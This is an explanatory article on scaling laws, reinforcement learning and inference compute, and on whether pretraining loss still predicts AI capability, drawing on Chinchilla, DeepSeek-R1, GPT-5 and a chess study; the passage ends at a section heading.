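# Reinforcement learning, inference compute and the link between pretraining loss and AI capability

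## Pretraining loss and the bridge from compute to capability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The network's average error at this task is its pretraining loss, which falls predictably as the developer uses more computation, or "compute". Many forecasts of advanced AI relied on this pattern. Forecasters projected how much compute developers would be able to buy, calculated the loss it would give them, and used that loss to predict capability. A rule for predicting capability from compute or loss is called a bridge. Two well-known timeline models, biological anchors and the Direct Approach, each contained one.

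Since late 2024, developers have found large gains outside pretraining. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and from extra computation while they answer. Neither lowers the pretraining loss, so a forecaster who watches only the loss could miss much of the improvement. Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier link from compute through loss to capability still holds.

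### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens of real text.

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

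A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true next token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this loss as its main measure, averaged over 1,024-token passages held out of training. An average loss of 1.94 nats means that the model gives the true next token a probability of about 0.14 (geometric mean), or roughly one in seven.

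Pretraining loss is an average over all the text, including boilerplate and punctuation as well as the decisive line of a proof. It also depends on which text a developer uses and how they split it into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are not directly comparable.

### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They estimated training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

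Two years later a DeepMind team refined the relation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

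Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.05 nats lower, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU (a test of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects), a gain of more than 7% over Gopher.

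So loss depends on how compute is split between parameters and data, as well as on the total. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, because the two exponents are close to each other, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. In practice it is about 20 to 1. If every developer kept to that ratio, loss would be a function of compute alone, which is the first step in linking compute to capability. But many developers use a different ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 to 1 is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately train small models for much longer to make them cheap to run.

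The constants are also less secure than two decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research group Epoch AI, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the curve. The original optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed constants made the fit worse still. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

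and it puts the Chinchilla model at about 1.97 instead of 1.94. That gap is small, but the two fits diverge on what comes next. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, takes the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86 on the published constants and from 1.97 to about 1.92 on the refitted ones, which is a fall about a quarter smaller. And extrapolation is exactly what a forecaster wants the formula for. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla fitting method on runs larger than those behind the fit, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

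Better training methods further complicate the link between compute and capability because they achieve a lower loss with the same compute. Forecasters usually account for them by using "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

### From loss to score

Pretraining loss matters mainly for what it predicts about capability. The second step from compute to capability is therefore to convert loss into a task score, usually with an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing, rises, and flattens near the top. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this practice: that average loss on held-out text is enough to predict performance on every task, and that a logistic curve describes the relation well.

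*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provided the best direct support for the first assumption. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same corpus, the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, varying only the model size and the amount of data. They trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored alike if their losses were equal. The 28 smaller models, each from its own complete training run, showed the same pattern, and so did most of the published data points for Meta's LLaMA models.

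Some abilities appeared late. On MMLU, on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and on grade-school math word problems in both languages, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with continuous measures, such as the probability that the model gave to the right choice. The threshold stayed where it was. (The figure of 2.2 belongs to their corpus and tokenizer. It does not sit on the same scale as Chinchilla's 1.94.)

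This was the strongest form of a view many people held before reasoning models: loss summarizes how much a model has learned, size and data matter only through loss, and new abilities appear once loss falls far enough. Later studies cast doubt on the step from loss to task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argued that errors compound when forecasts go through an intermediate measure such as loss. Their law predicts accuracy directly from training compute, and it extrapolated better on their models. That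 result is evidence against using loss as an intermediate step in forecasts, but not against the idea that pretraining determines capability.

An older objection is more relevant to the later use of RL. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that models with the same architecture and pretraining loss could still perform differently once researchers adapted them to particular tasks. Du and colleagues replied that the paper's theory covers only models close to the lowest possible loss, which large language models are not, and that their own claim concerned models that answer from a prompt without further training. The reply is fair, but RL is further training, so their experiment did not test its effects.

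### Two routes that leave the loss alone

RL on tasks with automatically checked answers repeats three steps: the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and a training update makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, from his course on post-training, uses the sum of all primes below 20 as a toy example. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77. For code, the checker runs tests.

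Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in published work. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, if two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failed ones. If all eight fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to good answers.

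The other route is inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. A user can let the model reason for longer, sample many answers and choose among them, or run a search that extends promising partial solutions and drops the rest. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^13 operations for a 100-token answer and a hundred times that for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Wolfe notes that OpenAI's o1, which brought this approach to wide attention in 2024, improved smoothly with more RL training and with more computation per answer.

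Neither RL nor inference compute changes the base model's pretraining loss. Inference compute leaves the network's weights unchanged. RL does change the weights, but the base model is the network as it was before RL. N and D in the Chinchilla law are therefore the same as before, and so is L. The RL-trained network's cross-entropy on the same held-out text would probably differ a little, but RL rewards correct answers rather than good predictions of ordinary prose, so there is no reason to expect cross-entropy to fall in step with the rise in scores.

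### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The plainest case of inference compute is trying again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Ordinary accuracy is pass@1, the probability that a single try succeeds. If that probability is 2%, the probability that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%, with no change in the model or its loss.

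That holds only if there is a way to identify the right answer among the hundred. A test suite can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Without such a check, an answer picked at random is right only 2% of the time, and a majority vote does no better if some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

The formula also applies only to individual problems. A benchmark average of 2% might mean that the model has a 2% chance on every problem, in which case it would solve about 87% of them with 100 tries at each. It might also mean that the model always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, in which case it would still solve only 2% with 100 tries.

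Krajewski and colleagues measured pass@k on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, for models with different training budgets. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of k, the number of samples per problem, and it fell more steeply for models with more pretraining compute. On that benchmark, extra samples helped better-trained models more. None of these models had been trained with RL for reasoning, so the result doesn't show how RL affects this relationship.

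### Three senses of decoupling

People can mean different things when they say that reasoning models have "decoupled" capability from loss. In an invented example, base model X has a loss of 2.0 and scores 40% on a test, and base model Y has a loss of 1.9 and scores 50%.

Under weak decoupling, reasoning training raises scores at every level of loss, but models with lower loss still score higher. For example, X scores 60% after reasoning training and Y scores 70%. The forecaster has to redraw the curve from loss to score but can keep the rest of the bridge from compute to capability. Abilities now appear at a higher loss than before, so they arrive sooner and with less pretraining compute.

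Partial decoupling means that loss predicts scores only once RL and inference compute are known. Model X, with heavy RL and long reasoning, might score 75% while model Y, with little of either, scores 60%, even though Y would score higher if both had the same RL and inference compute. Forecasters therefore need separate projections for pretraining, RL and inference, each of which may grow at its own rate and reach its own limits. They also need to state how much compute per answer they assume, because a model's score varies with it.

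Full decoupling is the claim that, when two models have the same RL and the same inference budget, knowing which had the lower pretraining loss does not help predict which will score higher. If this were true, forecasters could not use loss to predict capability, however well the Chinchilla law predicted the loss. They would have to extrapolate from RL compute, inference compute or the scores themselves.

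## The case that reasoning models have broken the bridge

The argument that reasoning models have broken the bridge from loss to capability has four premises:

1. A bridge must give one score for each loss. A forecaster who projects a loss of 1.9 needs the curve to return a single level of capability, give or take some scatter.
2. RL changes a model's score while the base model, and therefore the pretraining loss, stays the same.
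3. The change is large compared with what growth in pretraining bought over the same period. A small change would only add to the scatter around the curve.
4. Nobody can work out the size of the change from the loss. If RL added ten points to every model, a forecaster could move the curve up by ten points and go on using it.

The first two claims are hard to dispute because they follow from what a bridge is and how RL works, but the other two depend on the evidence. If those also hold, pretraining loss alone no longer predicts capability, so the two are at least partly decoupled.

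### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The cleanest public case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Most reasoning models go through several rounds of supervised training and RL, so it is hard to tell which step produced a gain. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the supervised step and ran RL directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the run.

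DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. At each RL step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format. The RL run took 10,400 steps and about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000.

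Their main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. The model scored 15.6% before RL and 77.9% after it. With majority voting, which samples many answers to a problem and takes the most common, it reached 86.7%. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* has the same starting score and the same majority-vote score, but gives 71.0% after RL. The 77.9% is the figure in the peer-reviewed version that Nature published later that year, as Nature Asia confirms in its press summary. (A majority vote produces one answer per problem, so on 30 problems its score moves in steps of 3.3 points. That may be why it did not change between versions.)

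DeepSeek built two other models on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model that does not reason at length, and DeepSeek-R1 is the full reasoning model, with supervised stages added to make its output more readable and more useful outside mathematics and code. All four models in the table therefore have the same pretraining loss.

| Test (score in %) | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
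| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

On AIME, the same pretraining loss corresponds to four different scores, ranging from 15.6% to 79.8%. The jump from 15.6% probably overstates what reasoning training added, because a raw base model has not learned to answer questions in a set format. V3 is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it is still very large, at 39 points instead of 62.

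It also held up when the team checked for leaked test problems. They had filtered benchmark questions out of the training data but acknowledged that the filter could not catch paraphrases, so they also tested the models on a 2025 AIME paper. V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems, and R1 solved an average of 11.3.

The other rows show much smaller gains, or none. R1-Zero beats its base model by less than two points on MMLU, one of the tests on which Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes fell on a single curve, so a forecaster who cared mainly about exam knowledge could have kept using that curve. R1-Zero barely beats V3 on software repairs, and Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on software tasks because the checks take too long to run. It does worse than the base model on following instructions. In this case, then, the link between pretraining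 loss and capability weakened a lot on the tests closest to what DeepSeek trained for, and little or not at all elsewhere.

Part of the AIME gain comes from inference compute. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and when the team doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, both length and score jumped. But extra compute helps little if a model hasn't been trained to use it. Guo and colleagues report that a majority vote over 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, only from 9.3% to 13.4% on the same test.

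### Reading the gain from the loss

DeepSeek's less successful runs suggest that a base model has to be good enough before RL can do much with it. Early in the project, the team tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. RL worked once the team moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the bridge, since perhaps a forecaster could use loss to predict when a base model will be good enough.

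DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, in two ways. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base on 800,000 examples generated with R1, a method called distillation, it scored 72.6%. The pretraining loss was identical, so the 26-point difference came from the later training, and no curve that predicts scores from loss alone could fit both results.

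Neither result supports full decoupling, because each comes from a single base and testing it requires comparing several. DeepSeek's other distilled models provide a better test, because DeepSeek fine-tuned several bases on the same 800,000 examples. Among the Qwen models, AIME scores rose with size, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. Among Meta's Llama models, the score rose from 50.4% at 8 billion to 70.0% at 70 billion. Larger bases scored higher within each family, as expected under weak decoupling. Size was a less reliable guide across families, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only matched the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

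This evidence is suggestive at best, because size is a rough stand-in for loss, the two smallest Qwen bases were specialized in mathematics, and distillation is supervised training, which may depend on the base model differently than RL does. Still, such a regular increase would be odd if loss no longer mattered at all.

### Reasoning traces in the pretraining data

R1-Zero is a clean case only if its base model learned little about long reasoning during pretraining, which is in some doubt. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the paper, the team write that they pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also write that the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the base model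 to much "reasoning trace data", meaning text that works through a problem step by step. They think this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out the good ones.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* cautions that RL may not account for all of R1's success. DeepSeek's researchers deny that this success depended on training on other companies' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

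Guo and colleagues also tested RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, so its training data could not contain the output of publicly available reasoning models. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So RL can produce a gain without training data from o1 or its successors, although this gain is far smaller than R1-Zero's. The base model could still have learned from ordinary worked solutions, which are common in mathematical text. DeepSeek's early attempts had failed with a model of about the same size, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics evidently can respond to RL when another of similar size does not.

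The bigger problem for the bridge is that such text changes what pretraining loss means. Suppose that worked solutions make up 1% of the held-out text, and that a better choice of training data lowers a model's loss on them by 0.5 nats, with no change elsewhere. The average falls by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats, a tenth of the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, which few forecasters would notice. Yet the model now gives good solutions much more probability, and RL depends on that coverage. Two base models with almost the same loss could therefore gain very different amounts from RL.

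A developer who pretrains on traces from another company's reasoning model gets some of the benefit of that company's RL, and the benefit then looks like a product of pretraining. This makes the effects of pretraining and RL harder to separate than the argument for a broken bridge assumes. It also supports a defense of the bridge, because a loss measured on reasoning text might predict the results of RL better than a loss averaged over all the data.

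### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

DeepSeek's results show what RL did to one base model, but not whether RL outweighed growth in pretraining at the largest developers. The best-known evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, which had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

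Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of money. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Then reasoning methods made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million, or about a ninth of the total. Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark. Its separate estimate for o1 was about ninefold. In *AI software progress*, Epoch says that on at least some benchmarks, reasoning models are as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

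Pretraining compute grew slowly among the best models over the same period. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Under the published Chinchilla constants, tripling the compute of a Chinchilla-sized model lowers its loss by about 0.04 nats, and by less for a larger model. So small a change is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4 and o3. Better training methods will have lowered the loss further, but outsiders don't know by how much, so this evidence supports the third premise but doesn't prove it.

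The reversal is good evidence that compute in the final training run no longer ranks models by itself. Three things limit what it says about loss:

- Epoch inferred the compute figures from outside, and they cover only the final run. It thinks that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 as a whole, once experiments count.
- Less compute does not have to mean a higher loss. If OpenAI's data and methods improved enough between the two models, GPT-5's base could have matched or beaten GPT-4.5's.
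- The two models differ in RL and inference compute as well as in pretraining. Even if GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, GPT-5's lead would show only partial decoupling. To test full decoupling, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-4.5 the same RL and the same budget for reasoning.

According to Epoch, OpenAI did not do that because post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too much compute for experiments while competitors were pressing. These constraints do not show whether the larger base would have produced the better reasoning model.

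### What GPT-4.5 got for its compute

Defenders of pretraining reply that GPT-4.5 is a poor example of pretraining failing. It improved on GPT-4o, and comparing the two isolates the effect of pretraining better than any other comparison between models that do not reason at length. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tries to measure whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as it should have, using eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so their training methods should differ little, and their scores give a trend of performance against pretraining compute. Extending the trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute gives a predicted performance roughly equal to GPT-4.5's, or slightly lower.

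If that is right, the old curve had not flattened by 2025, and developers had only found a more efficient way to improve capability. But training methods improved in the almost two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which weakens the comparison because the Llama trend excludes such improvements by design. A model with ten times the compute and two years of better methods should land well above the trend, so landing on it or slightly above it would be mildly disappointing.

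OpenAI may have been disappointed too. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's belief about a company's private judgment. But Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the popular name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) does not reason at length either. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it solved 50.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, slightly more than R1, but only 16.0% on AIME. So if You is right, pretraining compute did not reliably predict which models were better at coding even among those that do not reason at length, probably because of differences in data and ordinary post-training.

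### Larger pretraining runs in 2026

Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary. RL compute had been growing so fast from a small base that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and tripling it again would then require as much compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

There are signs that developers returned to larger pretraining runs in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud", on 23 April, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives no compute figure, but if its headline is correct, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without fully retraining a base model. That fits the view that most of the progress came from elsewhere, though the decision to train a new base for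 GPT-5.5 would also suggest that OpenAI still thought pretraining was worth the money.

The size of these runs is uncertain. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that Spud and Anthropic's Claude Mythos are plausibly the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27 operations in pretraining. That would exceed the largest known training run as of July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The estimate is based on how many parameters such a budget would call for, and it is less certain for Spud than for Mythos. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic launched Mythos at $125, which suggests that GPT-5.5 is the smaller model.

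A return to large pretraining runs is evidence against a full decoupling of pretraining loss from capability. Developers would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a better base model if, after the same RL, it did no better than a cheap one. They could be wrong about the benefit, but only they can see their own pretraining losses and results after RL.

### Losses that outsiders cannot compare

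OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the pretraining losses of their leading models, so outsiders cannot plot the scores of frontier reasoning models against the losses of their base models, which would be the natural way to settle the matter. People who argue about the frontier use compute instead of loss, and often have to estimate the compute as well.

Even if developers published their losses, the numbers would not be directly comparable. Suppose one developer reports a loss of 1.8 nats per token and another reports 2.1. If the first developer's tokens average four characters and the second's average five, the losses per character are 1.8/4 = 0.45 and 2.1/5 = 0.42, so the model with the higher reported loss is the better predictor. Dividing by characters corrects for the difference in tokenizers, but the loss also depends on the choice of text. Any given model will have a lower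 loss on a corpus full of boilerplate than on a corpus of research papers.

A fair comparison would measure every base model on the same text, which would have to be new to all of them. Researchers can do this with models whose base weights are public. For closed models, they would need the probability the base model assigns to each successive token, but developers usually offer access only to the finished model.

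The gap in pretraining compute between the open and closed models is also wide. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Results from open models may not hold for base models that much larger. To test full decoupling directly, researchers therefore need to train their own series of models, record the loss of each and then give them all the same RL, as one scaling study has done with chess.

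## The case that pretraining loss still predicts results after reinforcement learning

Chess makes such an experiment practical because small models can play it reasonably well, a program can check every move, and researchers can control which games the models learn from. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a series of language models on chess games, recorded each model's loss, and put many of them through the same further training. Pretraining loss predicted the scores after RL very closely, which is the best direct evidence so far against full decoupling.

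### Thirty-six RL runs on chess models

The models are ordinary language models with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for events such as check or promotion. The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. They used 11 compute budgets between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 operations, and measured the loss on games left out of training.

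After pretraining, the models could imitate human play but had never written out any reasoning. Shen and colleagues taught them to do so by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on worked examples. For each of 33,000 chess puzzles, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters sampled possible continuations of the game. The team joined these into a reasoning trace, made up entirely of chess moves, and used a chess engine to pick the best continuation as the answer. In the RL stage, each model made eight attempts at a puzzle, and an attempt received a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

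The RL experiments were less extensive than the pretraining experiments because RL costs more. The 36 RL runs started from models of only four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), pretrained on varying numbers of tokens. To find a scaling law, the team measured pass@1 on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models solved nearly all the easy ones.

### The law that links loss to the score after RL

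RL scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, but most of these runs were too short to reach the plateau. Within the range they covered, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to the score. Shen and colleagues therefore drew a straight line through each run and asked whether pretraining could predict the line's height and slope. Their law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

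R is the pass@1 score after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens (D in the Chinchilla law). C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount the team set at 10^20 operations. Logarithms are base 10. When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score at the reference amount of RL compute. This score falls along an exponential curve as the loss rises. The function g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

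Loss predicted the height of the line very well, and the link was stronger with more RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 when the team compared the models at 10^16 operations of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. At 0.99, ranking the models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by score. An exponential curve in loss explained about 70% of the variance in scores before RL and 98% at the reference amount of RL.

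The figure of 0.99 is less reliable than it looks, because it compares fitted lines rather than measured scores. The team counts ten operations per parameter for each token of RL: two to write the token, two to evaluate it with a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. The longest runs took 5,000 steps with 2,048 answers per step, each of at most 3,072 tokens. For a 20-million-parameter model, that is less than 10^19 operations, so the model's "score at 10^20" comes from extending a straight line at least tenfold beyond the data. The real curve would probably have flattened by then, since the 20-million-parameter runs were the only ones long enough to approach a plateau.

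As a better test of the law, the team left out each run in turn, fitted f and g to the other 35, and predicted the whole curve of the missing run. The typical error in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.010 when they used the model's measured loss and 0.019 when they also had to predict the loss from N and T. They estimated that the ten smallest-model runs would level off at scores between 0.12 and 0.47, with generally higher ceilings for models with lower loss.

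The slope depends mostly on how many tokens a model saw in pretraining. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of that number was 0.84, and in the joint fit the coefficient on tokens was about twice the one on parameters. So more pretraining data helped a model start RL from a better position and learn faster from then on.

Shen and colleagues combined this law with a Chinchilla-style fit of their own pretraining losses to find the best way to split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20%, at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. Somewhat different shares would score almost as well. At small budgets, starting RL early did not help, because the extra RL could not make up for the poor pretraining.

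### How much RL makes up for a worse base model

In an invented example, checkpoint A (a saved copy of a model) scores 0.40 at the reference RL compute. Checkpoint B, which has had less pretraining and has a higher loss, scores 0.30 at the same compute and gains 0.04 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. To reach 0.40, B needs 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 tenfold increases, or 10^2.5 ≈ 316 times as much RL compute as A.

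A would also improve if its developer had the same compute. Suppose A gains 0.05 per tenfold increase because it saw more pretraining tokens. With 316 times the reference compute, A scores 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 and B scores 0.40, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.125.

This is partial decoupling, because the model with the lower loss still scores higher when both models get equal RL compute. Someone who knows only the two losses cannot tell which model scores higher, because B may have had far more RL. Full decoupling would require f to be flat, and it is steep in the chess data. The decoupling would be weak if every developer used the same amount of RL, but developers choose very different amounts.

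The law also implies that size and data matter beyond their effect on loss, contrary to the older view. Two chess models can reach the same loss, one by being large and the other by training for longer. They would score about the same at the reference amount of RL, but the one trained on more tokens would usually gain more from additional RL. A forecaster would then need N and T as well as L.

Frontier models are much larger than these chess models. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest chess model in the RL runs. When Shen and colleagues left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from smaller models, the typical error was 0.048, about three times the error for any other size. Forecasters also have to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. The chess models also shared one kind of data, one tokenizer and one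 recipe for later training, unlike models from different laboratories. The team warn against reading their exponents as quantitative predictions for language models.

### What RL changed in the choice of moves

Chess has few enough legal moves that the team could calculate the probability a model gave to each one. They did this for one 50-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens, averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes lifted the correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. On others, it made the model's most probable wrong move even more likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

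One hard puzzle shows both effects. The pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a single wrong move and almost none on the correct one. After 750 steps of RL, the model ranked the correct move first but also gave substantial probability to a different wrong move.

RL did more than concentrate probability on moves the model already favored. If it had only done that, raising the old probabilities to some power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. The best such fit closed only about 17% of the gap between the model before RL and the model after 750 steps. But even the rare moves that RL promoted had some probability beforehand, so Yue and colleagues could still be right that RL mainly draws out what a base model can already do.

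These mixed effects help explain why RL raised pass@1 throughout, while pass@16 in the larger models stayed almost flat and sometimes fell. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than RL with the same compute. The base model therefore matters even more to a user who can take many samples and check them.

### The same pattern in mathematics

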